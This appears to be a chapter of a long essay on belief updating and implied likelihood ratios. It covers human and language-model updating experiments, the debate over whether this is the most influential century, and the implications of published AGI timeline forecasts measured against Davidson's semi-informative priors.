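Conservatism is hard to reconcile with everyday life, where people often jump to conclusions. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, attribute the difference to the strength of the evidence. People often know which direction to update but not how far. If they settle on a moderate update, they make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. Edwards saw a hint of this in 1965, when his students' answers were too extreme only if each observation provided almost no evidence.

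Augenblick and colleagues told 500 people about a green deck with more spades than diamonds and a purple deck with more diamonds than spades. The decks were equally likely. Each participant saw one card and gave the probability that it came from each deck, and the researchers repeated this with 16 different strengths of evidence. If S is the natural logarithm of the true likelihood ratio, people acted on average as if it were

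perceived S = 0.88 × S^0.76

The table converts this curve back into likelihood ratios.

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on | Correct probability, from 50% | Probability people give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 52% | 54% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 75% | 72% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 91% | 84% |
| 25 | 8.5 | 96% | 89% |
| 100 | 17 | 99% | 94% |

People infer too much from evidence when the likelihood ratio is below about 1.8 and too little when it is higher. Earlier experiments with a single chip or card missed the overinference because they never used a ratio below 1.5. The pattern also held in a second experiment with priors of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, where participants also showed modest base-rate neglect.

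Card games are artificial, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning at different points in an imaginary game. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth quarter, which are much stronger evidence. Prices in sports betting and stock-option markets similarly moved too much when the outcome was far off and the news was weak, and too little or about the right amount close to the end.

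Surveys of economic forecasters fit this account fairly well. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, note that these surveys mostly show overreaction, especially at longer horizons, while bookbag-style experiments mostly show underreaction. But strength may not be the only factor. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* presents a model in which people who overlook one feature of the evidence show the usual pattern, but people who overlook several may not.

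### Testing a series of forecasts

Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of most evidence about AI. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) devised a test that requires only a person's successive probabilities for the same event, not the true ratio.

Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who updates consistently, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, let p be the present probability and q the next one. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

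(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A consistent updater can't expect their next probability to be higher or lower than their current one, or they would already have changed it. The average of p − q is therefore zero, and so is the average of the whole expression. No uncertainty remains once the answer is known, so the expected movement over the whole series is p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability.

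For example, the chance that two coin tosses both land heads is 25%, so expected movement is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Half the time the first toss is tails and the probability drops to 0%, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. Otherwise it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The average of 0.0625 and 0.3125 is 0.1875.

Too much movement suggests overreaction or base-rate neglect, and too little suggests underreaction or sticking to a first impression. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People who moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others, so the excess seems to be partly a personal trait. These forecasters erred in the opposite direction from Edwards's students, as we would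 expect if most geopolitical news is weak evidence.

The test needs a lot of data. A forecaster who starts at 10% and swings between 10% and 30% adds only 0.04 to their total movement with each swing. A consistent updater starting at 10% has at most a 5% chance of exceeding a total of 1.64, and this forecaster would need 42 swings to exceed it. A single series of forecasts can never fail the test for moving too little, because a consistent updater may approach the right answer in tiny steps. Even with 200 independent questions that start at 50% and are all eventually settled, worst-case bounds allow total movement between 14.6 and 85.4, where the expected total is 50.

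A sharper version of this test averages the excess movement over many separate changes in probability. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when total movement is at least 3. That takes about 12 settled questions that start at 50%, or about 34 that start at 10%. Long-range forecasts that change in small steps need far more. A series that goes from 10% to 12% and then 15% adds only 0.0013, so reaching 3 would take over 2,000 such series. The test also assumes independent observations, but forecasts about AI tend to change in response to the same news, and successive panel forecasts of AI risk are few and closely related.

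### Do language models update consistently?

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, ran a similar check on language models. They took pairs of competing propositions and measured the probability a model assigned to each before and after it was given a piece of evidence. The observed update is the change in the log-odds between the two propositions. To get the expected update, they measured the probability the model assigned to the text of the evidence when it followed each proposition, and took the logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities.

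Across 6,460 cases per model, the correlation between expected and observed updates ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. Larger models were generally more consistent. The slope matters too, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. The slope plays the same role as Grether's c, and it was between 0.30 and 0.48 in the models that the paper tabulates, so they updated too little, as the students did. Imran and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the evidence texts were much less probable than the short names of the propositions.

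The expected update comes from the model's own probabilities, so the experiment measures consistency, not accuracy. A model could misjudge what the evidence shows and still get a perfect score. The models were also small and had been trained only to predict text, which makes them a poor guide to the systems people now use for forecasting.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, studied a system much closer to those. It searches the web for up to ten steps and keeps a running belief state, made up of a probability and a written summary of the evidence for and against. Murphy scored it on 400 forecasting questions, using an index on which perfect forecasts get 100 and a constant answer of 50% gets 50. Without the belief state, the system scored about 70 with either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3 Flash. Adding it raised the score by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1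 Pro and 2.0 points with Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference with GPT-5.4.

The system records a probability at every step, so we can calculate its implied ratios. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the forecast started at 50% and fell to 5%, a ratio of 19 to 1 against, after the system read that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65%, a ratio of 35 to 1 in favour, after the system read that the US president had ordered the change and Google Maps had adopted it. In the last step, the forecast fell to 28%, a ratio of about 5 to 1 against, without any new search result. The system had reconsidered the fact that the site used fixed map images, which take a long time to replace. The name didn't appear before the deadline.

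Murphy also tried replacing these intuitive updates with Bayes' theorem. A language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the answer were yes, and again if it were no. The system converted each pair of ratings into a likelihood ratio and multiplied the ratios. On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the intuitive updates and 63.1 for the starting probabilities alone. That version worked best when Murphy raised each ratio to the power of 0.35, which reduces a ratio of 25 to about 3. Another version worked best when it ignored the search results. Asking the model directly for a likelihood ratio was even worse, because the answers were too large and often pointed the wrong way.

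The benefit of shrinking the ratios makes conservatism seem more reasonable. Draws from a known bookbag are independent, so discounting them is a mistake, but discounting search results that repeat each other can be correct. The students may have been applying a habit that works well enough outside the laboratory.

### What this means for reading AI forecasts

A gap between an implied ratio and the strength of the cited evidence is normal. Students who knew the exact mix of chips were often wrong by a factor of ten, and AI forecasters have much less information. A tenfold gap therefore isn't a sign of dishonesty or unusual carelessness.

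The likely direction of the error depends on whether the evidence came as one strong item or many weak ones. Suppose a forecaster who responds to evidence like the people in the card experiment has moved from 1% to 20%, an implied likelihood ratio of about 25. If they moved because of one striking result, its true ratio would have to be about 250, and 20% is too low. If they instead followed AI news for years and adjusted a little after each of 22 independent items with a true ratio of 1.1, the combined ratio is about 8. That justifies a rise to only 8%, or less if the items overlap.

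The results of the card experiment may not carry over neatly to AI forecasts. People tend to stay close to their prior when they can't tell which way evidence points, and Augenblick and colleagues expect underreaction in such cases even if the evidence is weak. Some AI news is ambiguous in this way. For example, a company that spends twice as much on computing power for the same improvement might be confident or might be running into diminishing returns. A forecaster who considers all the evidence at once, instead of item by item, may also underreact to the amount of it, as people did with the 40 to 20 sample of cards. Readers can't tell from a published prior and posterior whether either of these happened, but a dated record of the probabilities in between would at least show whether the forecaster moved in one jump or in many small steps.

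## Can arguments about AI overcome a one-in-100,000 prior?

Few people who publish a prior and a posterior work out how strong their evidence would have to be, but William MacAskill did. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019) gives a prior of 1 in 100,000 that this is the most influential century ever, a broader claim than any forecast of AGI. MacAskill argues that the case for the claim, which rests mainly on AI and the risk of human extinction, is far too weak to make it likely. Critics then applied the same arithmetic to his own posterior, and the results were awkward for him. The exchange is probably the fullest published use of implied likelihood ratios in debates about AI.

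MacAskill measures a time's influence by how much good a person could expect to do by spending resources then rather than investing them, counting mainly the effects on the very long-run future. Hunter-gatherers may have had large effects on later history, but they couldn't have known how to improve it, so their time doesn't count as very influential.

Two views would, if true, make our own time exceptional. The first, whose best-known proponents are Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that AI will soon overtake human intelligence, and its goals, or those of whoever controls it, will then determine the rest of the future. The second is that we have recently become able to destroy ourselves but will be much safer in a few centuries, once we are wiser or have settled other planets.

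### The prior and the evidence it demands

MacAskill sets the end of time at a trillion years, about when the last stars will form, and gives civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. Its expected lifespan is then one million centuries, only one of which can be the most influential, so the prior for this century is 1 in a million. Later centuries have fewer people still to come, so they are less likely to be the most influential. He therefore spreads the probability over only the first tenth of civilisation's history, which raises the prior to 1 in 100,000. He calls all of this very rough.

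MacAskill calculates that raising a prior of 1 in 100,000 to a posterior of 1 in 10 requires a likelihood ratio of 10,000, though dividing the odds instead of the probabilities gives 11,111. He puts the ratio for a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05 at about 3, and notes that a ratio of 100 already counts as "decisive". The arguments about AI and extinction are informal. They don't rest on data, and mostly don't rest on trends or well-understood mechanisms either, and few outside critics had examined them closely when he wrote. He sees no reason to trust them much more than the trial, let alone to give them 3,000 times its weight.

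A 3,000-fold gap is smaller than it sounds, since nine independent trials, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would have a combined ratio of 19,683. But most arguments that this century is special share assumptions about how technology will develop, so they are far from independent.

MacAskill's description of the evidence is also out of date, because people who expect advanced AI soon can now cite years of improving AI test scores. Those scores are evidence about what AI will be able to do, but they are much weaker evidence that whoever controls it will determine the course of the future.

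### How many centuries would have looked like the most influential?

MacAskill also reaches a similar conclusion without judging how strong the arguments are. Suppose that people living in the most influential century would certainly have evidence that seemed to show it, and that people in any other century would have such evidence 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then at most 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to a posterior of only about 1 in 1,000. In a history of 100,000 centuries, the most influential one would have the evidence, but so would about 1,000 others.

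The 1% corresponds to one misleading century in the past 10,000 years. MacAskill thinks this is generous to the other side, since people might have had such evidence at the birth of Christianity or Islam, during the Reformation, at the start of the industrial revolution or in the world wars. If ten of those hundred centuries were misleading, the likelihood ratio falls to 10 and the posterior to 1 in 10,000. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020), a revised version of his argument, adds the example of the philosopher Li Si, who told the ruler of Qin that his chance to unify China was the one moment in 10,000 ages.

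The true rate could also be lower. A commenter on MacAskill's 2019 post points out that the Roman poet Lucretius and Isaac Newton both noticed rapid invention around them and explained it away by arguing that humanity was young. Another commenter suspects that most people before about 1500 saw history as stagnant or cyclical. Nobody seems to have counted, so the ceiling of 100 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

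MacAskill also calls the claim "fishy". A shuffled pack of cards has about 10^68 possible orders, yet when someone deals an ordinary-looking one, we believe what we see. If the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. He thinks we should also suspect our reasoning when it puts us at the centre of history, because present events are easier to notice than past or future ones, and people who want more action on extinction risk have a motive to exaggerate the risk. This is a good reason for caution, but the 1% already allows for it, since faulty reasoning is one of the main ways that people in an ordinary century could come to think theirs was special. A reader who applies the ceiling of 100 therefore shouldn't discount the evidence again for fishiness.

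### Applying the method to MacAskill's own estimate

In a footnote, MacAskill puts his own posterior between 0.1% and 1%, and says the range feels "very made-up and very unstable". With a prior of 1 in 100,000, that range implies a likelihood ratio between 100 and 1,010. The lower ratio is equal to his ceiling, and the upper is about ten times higher. He was moved by general facts about our situation, such as how early we live in a potentially long history and how fast the economy is growing.

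The revised version has a much lower prior. MacAskill now considers the claim that "we" are among the million most influential people ever, in a civilisation that goes on to have an astronomical population. He relies on the self-sampling assumption, the principle that before looking at the evidence you should treat yourself as a random member of everyone who will ever live. If there are n people, your prior for being among the m most influential is m/n, just as your prior for being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. With 100 trillion people, the prior is 1 in 100 million. A posterior of 1 in 10 then needs a ratio of about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million. (A footnote in the chapter defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence over the probability of its negation, which is actually the posterior odds. The calculation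 itself uses the right quantity.)

Gregory Lewis, a frequent forecaster, asked MacAskill for his posterior on this version. If the risk arguments have a likelihood ratio of at most 100, they can raise a prior of 1 in 100 million to only 1 in a million. MacAskill answered that his central estimate was nearer 0.1%, because we are early, on a single planet and in a period of fast growth, which together should produce an enormous update. Lewis then calculated how large that update had to be.

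| Move | Likelihood ratio | What has to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million | 100 | Arguments about AI and extinction, at their ceiling |
| 1 in a million to 0.1% | 1,001 | Earliness, a single planet and fast growth |
| 0.1% to 10% | 111 | Whatever would persuade someone who gives the claim 10% |

The first two rows multiply to about 100,000. Earliness, the single planet and fast growth must account for a factor of at least 1,000 of that, ten times the "decisive" level. Yet MacAskill says the arguments from these facts are "far from watertight" and lists several weaknesses. For example, fast growth makes long-term plans harder to carry out, and a civilisation on two planets would be hardly any safer from a hostile superintelligence than one on a single planet.

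Lewis's arithmetic is correct and greatly weakens the original argument. MacAskill uses the figure of 10 million to show how far the evidence falls short of supporting a 10% posterior. But his own posterior already implies a likelihood ratio of 100,000, so he differs from someone at 10% by a factor of only 111. Lewis asks why, if informal considerations can justify a ratio of 100,000, further informal arguments about AI couldn't justify the remaining factor of 111.

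Lewis raises three other problems. One is that the chapter's priors run from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million trillion, a span of ten orders of magnitude, while MacAskill's posterior stays near 0.1%. Lewis doubts that we can know the posterior much better than we know the prior.

Another is that few people can judge a likelihood ratio above 100 even roughly, unless they observed the evidence directly. Errors in ratios this large can change the conclusion. Suppose a central estimate of 0.3% could be wrong by a factor of up to 100,000 in either direction, with every order of magnitude equally likely. About a quarter of the possible values would then be above 50%.

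Lewis's most serious complaint is that MacAskill treats background knowledge inconsistently. People who argue that AI makes this century pivotal already know that we live early and on one planet, so their prior includes those facts. MacAskill leaves the facts out, gets a tiny prior, and objects that the AI arguments can't overcome it. He then uses the same facts to raise his own posterior, which Lewis calls a bait and switch. In Good's criminal trial, this would be like leaving the village out of the prior, calling the remaining evidence too weak, and only then mentioning the village.

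MacAskill conceded some of this and made some late edits to the chapter. He said he hadn't meant to sound confident in a particular posterior, and agreed that a forecaster could start from an overall judgement and treat the base rate as a reason to lower it. But he thought the charge of "bait and switch" was not entirely fair, since we have to notice how improbable it is to live on a single planet before we can learn anything from it. He also found it striking that our earliness supports the claim far more strongly than the familiar arguments about AI do.

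### How much does living early explain?

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that nearly all the improbability in MacAskill's claim comes from our living early in human history. Perhaps a tenth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, so being in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people. Anyone who demands extraordinary evidence that this century is pivotal should therefore demand almost as much evidence that we are early, and might conclude instead that humanity has a short future or that we live in a computer simulation of the past.

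A short calculation supports this. Let N be the number of people who will ever live, H the claim that you are among the million most influential and E the fact that you are among the first 100 billion. Then P(H) is 10^6/N, P(E) is 10^11/N, and Bayes' theorem gives

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × (10^6/N) / (10^11/N) = P(E given H) / 100,000

The size of the future population, N, does not affect the highest possible posterior, because a larger N lowers the prior and strengthens the evidence from earliness by the same factor. This largely answers Lewis's complaint about the ten orders of magnitude. With 100 trillion people, earliness can have a likelihood ratio of up to 1,000, and with a trillion trillion people, up to 10 trillion, but the highest possible posterior is 1 in 100,000 in both cases.

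The table continues the calculation for a future of 100 trillion people, with an invented group in the last row. Each row assumes that the million most influential people all belong to that row's group, so the probabilities are upper limits.

| What you know about yourself | Highest probability of being among the million | Ratio for this step |
|---|---|---|
| You are one of 100 trillion people | 1 in 100 million | – |
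| You are among the first 100 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| You are one of the 8 billion alive now | 1 in 8,000 | 12.5 |
| You are one of 10 million living people with unusual means and interest in the long-run future | 1 in 10 | 889 |

Earliness alone therefore can't justify MacAskill's 0.1%. That probability is impossible for a randomly chosen living person on this definition, because 0.1% of 8 billion people is 8 million, and only a million people can be among the million most influential ever. The figure is possible only for members of a much smaller group, such as the people likely to read a philosophy chapter on the subject. If that group has 10 million members, a 0.1% chance each means that it includes 10,000 of the million most influential people ever.

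The table also shows that arguments about AI would need to support the assumption behind the upper limits, that a large share of the most influential people live around now. They don't need to show that we live early, because we know that from the date. Someone could reasonably estimate the share at 1% or 50%, and those estimates differ by a factor of 50 rather than 10 million.

MacAskill agrees that earliness calls for an enormous update, but thinks the share could be small. For instance, we might be unable to affect the dangers we face, or our values might be badly mistaken. He also offers direct evidence against the claim. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival, so we should prefer that such a person had passed their resources on to us. If influence has grown with knowledge, and knowledge keeps growing, the most influential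 people are probably still to come. MacAskill doesn't give this argument a likelihood ratio. If it were 1/3, the evidence in favour would need a ratio of about 300,000, instead of 100,000, to leave his probability at 0.1%.

Shlegeris also objected that the 2019 argument implied that extinction was almost impossible. A 0.01% chance of surviving ten billion centuries, with the same risk in each, means a risk of about one in a billion per century. The objection no longer applies because MacAskill restated the prior as 1/n on the assumption that civilisation lasts n centuries, which leaves open how long it will last. Shlegeris accepted that this solved the problem.

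### Ord's alternative prior

The philosopher Toby Ord agrees that the evidence couldn't overcome a prior of 1 in 100,000, but rejects the prior. In a comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he argues that the prior probability of being the most influential time should be lower for later periods, not spread evenly up to an arbitrary end date. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of someone's values can each happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one.

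Ord's model is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose that a pivotal event has the same unknown chance r in every century, and that at the outset every value of r from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n centuries without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is

∫ r(1 − r)^n dr / ∫ (1 − r)^n dr = 1/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the answer is 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers a starting distribution that gives more weight to values of r near 0 and 1, which makes it 1 in 4,002.

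He then counts people instead of centuries. About one in 20 people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century is more like a twentieth of human history than a two-thousandth. This raises the prior to about 5%, or 2.5% with his preferred distribution. A posterior of 10% then requires a likelihood ratio of only 2.1 or 4.3, respectively. A single trial with a p-value of 0.05 would provide roughly enough evidence.

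MacAskill objects that the result of Laplace's rule depends heavily on when we start counting. With centuries as the unit, starting from the first civilisations 10,000 years ago gives about 1%, and starting from the industrial revolution gives over 20%. He also argues that the rule fails for other superlatives, since the first person ever to live would have to give themselves a 50% chance of being the strongest person in history. He adds that if we know there will be exactly three people, the rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the most influential. These add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1 because one of the three must be the most influential.

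The last two objections show that Laplace's rule gives the probability of an event, not of holding a record. Ord accepts this and would use the rule only when one occurrence prevents later ones. His 5% is then the chance of a pivotal event in the coming century, which could be extinction, whereas MacAskill's claim requires humanity to survive and flourish. Because the claims differ, a reader can't calculate an implied ratio from Ord's prior and MacAskill's posterior.

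Ord's rule also implies that the pivotal event should probably have happened already. The chance of it not happening in the 2,000 centuries so far is only 1 in 2,001, which he admits reflects poorly on the prior. The problem is much smaller if we count people instead of centuries. About 20 groups as large as today's population have lived so far, and if each group counts as one period, the chance of no event is 1 in 21.

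MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring, because any reasons for expecting early people to be influential should count as evidence and stay out of the prior. That is a reasonable way to separate the two, since both methods should give the same posterior. But then the tiny prior can't be an argument against the claim until that evidence has been counted. Ord's more modest point that the probability should fall over time therefore holds even if his formula doesn't, and the whole argument depends on how quickly it falls.

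### What if humanity may not last?

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects to the assumption of a vast future. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who coined the phrase "hinge of history", meant that humanity's survival is in doubt and depends on what we do. In MacAskill's version, we are highly influential and an astronomical number of people will follow us. If we knew that to be true, preventing extinction would not be urgent, because we would know that it wasn't going to happen soon.

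Mogensen suggests requiring only that the expected number of future people is astronomical, which greatly changes the prior. Let N be the number of people still to come, including those now alive, in millions. For any known N, the self-sampling assumption gives a prior of 1/N. When N is uncertain, we have to average 1/N over its possible values. The 2019 post seems to average N first and then take 1 over the result, which is a mistake.

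The two calculations differ greatly when there is a real chance of a short future. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. That possibility alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. MacAskill's figure for a future of a trillion trillion people is 1 in a million trillion, which is 13 trillion times smaller.

Mogensen is right about the mathematics, but the correction doesn't make the claim easy to establish. Moving from 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 still takes a likelihood ratio of about 8,600, not much less than the 11,111 in MacAskill's first version. The prior is still low mostly because the question is about a million people out of billions. If we ask about centuries instead, a 10% chance that this century is the last gives a prior of at least 10% that it is the most influential one left. That would do little to support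 the hypothesis, because the last century would qualify even if nobody living in it could prevent the end.

MacAskill also has a good reason for including the vast future. He thinks Parfit would have accepted that if humanity survives the next few centuries, we are among the most influential people ever. Anyone who believes this and thinks survival is reasonably likely must give a substantial probability to the version with a vast future. For example, someone who is 30% confident in Parfit's conditional claim and gives survival a 50% chance must give that version a probability of 15%. They still have to justify a probability so far above the low prior, although the fact that we live so early can provide much of the justification.

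Mogensen also points out that MacAskill's argument from growing knowledge assumes that we are more influential than everyone who lived before us. That claim has a very low prior too under the self-sampling assumption, yet MacAskill accepts it after briefly comparing us with people in 1600, 1920 and 1970. Evidently he doesn't always require extraordinary evidence for claims this improbable.

### Karnofsky's smaller gap

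Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) makes the positive case, giving a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century, because AI may bring about a world that humans no longer run and that could remain stable for billions of years. He considers several priors. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on the definition, so if our future is as long as our past, the prior is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior is below 1 in 10 million.

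Karnofsky prefers a prior near 1 in 1,000. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already produced computers and spacecraft, so he considers a 10% chance of launching a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries reasonable. Spread evenly, that is 1 in 1,000 per century. He describes the gap between this prior and his forecast as about 100-fold. Dividing the probabilities gives 150 to 300, and dividing the odds gives an implied likelihood ratio of 176 to 428. His evidence therefore has to be two to four times as strong as the 100-fold figure implies.

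The next table shows how much the choice of prior matters. The priors are for somewhat different claims, so each ratio shows only how strong the evidence for its claim would have to be.

| Prior | Whose | Ratio needed for a 10% posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | MacAskill, revised version | 11.1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | MacAskill, 2019 | 11,111 |
| 1 in 77,000 | Mogensen, lower limit from his example | 8,555 |
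| 1 in 2,002 | Ord, Laplace's rule over centuries | 222 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Karnofsky | 111 |
| 1 in 20 | Ord, Laplace's rule over people | 2.1 |

Karnofsky's prior is almost the same as MacAskill's posterior, and for similar reasons. MacAskill regards rapid growth as the best argument that our time is unusual. Even 2% a year can't last for another 10,000 years, because the economy would then have to be 10^19 times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, he argues, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls in our own 10,000 years. Spread over 100 centuries, this is again 1 in 1,000 per century. The two therefore roughly agree on the probability implied by the general facts about our situation, but disagree about how far the specific case for AI should change it.

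Karnofsky offers more evidence that this century is unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and serious attempts to build AI are less than a century old. Some of this evidence overlaps with his prior, which already reflects how quickly civilisation has developed, so updating fully on all of it would count the overlap twice.

Karnofsky also distrusts arguments as general as MacAskill's. Some people presumably do live in the most important century, and he thinks we should be suspicious of any reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. But a rule can be sensible even if it gives the wrong answer in one century. If people in 1,000 other centuries have equally convincing evidence that theirs is the most important, and everyone with such evidence believes it, people will be wrong in 1,000 centuries and right in one. His worry is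 justified only if people in the most important century could have better evidence than people in the others.

The dispute again depends on the rate of false alarms. From a prior of 1 in 1,000, even MacAskill's ceiling of 100 on the likelihood ratio would allow a posterior of 9%. For a posterior of 15%, evidence as persuasive as Karnofsky's must appear in no more than 1 in 176 of the centuries that aren't the most important. For 30%, it must appear in no more than 1 in 428.

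Since his prior already accounts for rapid progress, the rate has to come from centuries of rapid progress, not all of history. There have been only two or three, and MacAskill's list of times that may have seemed pivotal includes the start of the industrial revolution and both world wars. If one such century in three produced equally persuasive evidence, the ceiling would be 3 and the posterior only 0.3%. But two or three centuries are far too few to distinguish a rate of 1 in 3 from 1 in 30, let alone to show that the rate is below 1 in 176. Karnofsky's estimate must therefore rest on the details of the case about AI, especially how soon it will arrive and whether its effects will be permanent.

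## What do published AGI timelines imply about the evidence?

Karnofsky's case that this may be the most important century depends heavily on when advanced AI arrives. In 2021 he published probabilities that it would arrive by 2036, 2060 and 2100, and compared them with Davidson's prior, which leaves out nearly everything people have learned about how AI systems work. The implied likelihood ratios are about 1.3 for 2036, 6.7 for 2060 and 8 for 2100. The evidence is the same in all three cases, so the differences between the ratios must come from the dates.

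### How Davidson's prior works

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Since then, this person has heard only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI. The prior is the probability this person should assign to AGI being built by a later date.

The model treats research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. If a trial is one calendar year, Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord applied to pivotal centuries, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 after 64 years of failure. But the rule starts with a 50% chance of success on the first trial, so someone using it in 1956 would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. Those chances are absurdly high for an ambitious research project.

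Davidson therefore generalises the rule by letting the user choose two numbers. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly failures change that opinion. It works as if the user had already seen v successes in v × N imaginary trials. Real failures are added to the imaginary trials, so after n of them the chance that the next trial succeeds is

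v / (v × N + n) = 1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then 50 years of failure lower the annual chance to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/150 with one and 1/105 with ten. Davidson finds the first update much too large and the last much too small, and mostly uses one virtual success. The chance that the next m trials all fail is then a product in which almost everything cancels:

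(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … = (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1)

The chance of AGI within those m trials is therefore m/(N + n + m − 1). With Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

The figure of 1/300 is a judgement based on several reference classes. Davidson gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and lists 11 successes that took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list omits, he suggests a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years, which corresponds to 1/300. Well-known mathematical conjectures, which he considers the least relevant class, suggest about 1/170. He thinks anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 is reasonable. (Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide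 to the model, gives the best guess as 4%, but that is the model's answer for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would make the answer 15%.)

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, so Davidson also counts trials in two other ways. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 under each definition of a trial.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
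| A 1% increase in the total years worked by AI researchers | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop an AI system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Counting researchers instead of calendar years raises the estimate because AI research has grown unusually fast. Davidson sets the first-trial probability so that the two methods agree for a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research. AI research grew by about 11% a year, so each year counts as roughly 2.5 trials. The 64 years without AGI count as about 160 trials and the next 16 years as 40, so the probability of AGI in those 16 years is 40/499, or 8%.

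Computing power grew even faster. Its price fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, and Davidson expected it to fall by another factor of 100 by 2036 while spending on the largest systems rose. He converted this growth into a probability by averaging four methods, three of which use estimates of the computation done by a human brain or by all of evolution.

The final estimate gives each definition an initial weight of 30% and puts the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. Davidson then updates these weights by Bayes' theorem, so versions of the model that assigned a high probability to AGI by 2020 lose weight. The resulting probability of AGI is 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. It rises more slowly after 2036 because Davidson assumes that the number of researchers will then grow by only about 4% a year and that spending on the largest systems will stop growing.

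### Karnofsky's ratios at three horizons

Karnofsky forecasts transformative AI, by which he mainly means systems that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

| Horizon | Davidson's prior (range) | Karnofsky's forecast | Implied likelihood ratio | Ratio across the range of priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% (1–18%) | over 10% | 1.3 | 11 to 0.5 |
| 2060 | 13% (3–25%) | about 50% | 6.7 | 32 to 3.0 |
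| 2100 | 20% (5–35%) | about two thirds | 8 | 38 to 3.7 |

Transformative AI and AGI are slightly different events. Davidson's AGI could do everything Karnofsky's systems do, so transformative AI should arrive no later than AGI. Its prior should therefore be somewhat higher, which would lower the ratios. But the ratio for 2036 could be higher than 1.3, since "over 10%" might mean 11% or 20%.

Karnofsky concludes from the comparison that his forecast doesn't face an "enormous burden of proof". The central ratios support him, since even a ratio of 8 is only "substantial" on Jeffreys's scale and "positive" on Kass and Raftery's. But a forecast can imply a much stronger claim than its ratio for a single horizon shows.

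"AGI by 2060" covers arrival in 2025 as well as in 2055, and the evidence may fit one date far better than the other. The probability of the evidence if AGI arrives by 2060 is an average over all arrival dates up to then, weighted by their prior probabilities. The probability if AGI doesn't arrive by 2060 is a similar average over later dates and "never". Moving the horizon shifts some dates from one average to the other, so the same evidence gives a different likelihood ratio.

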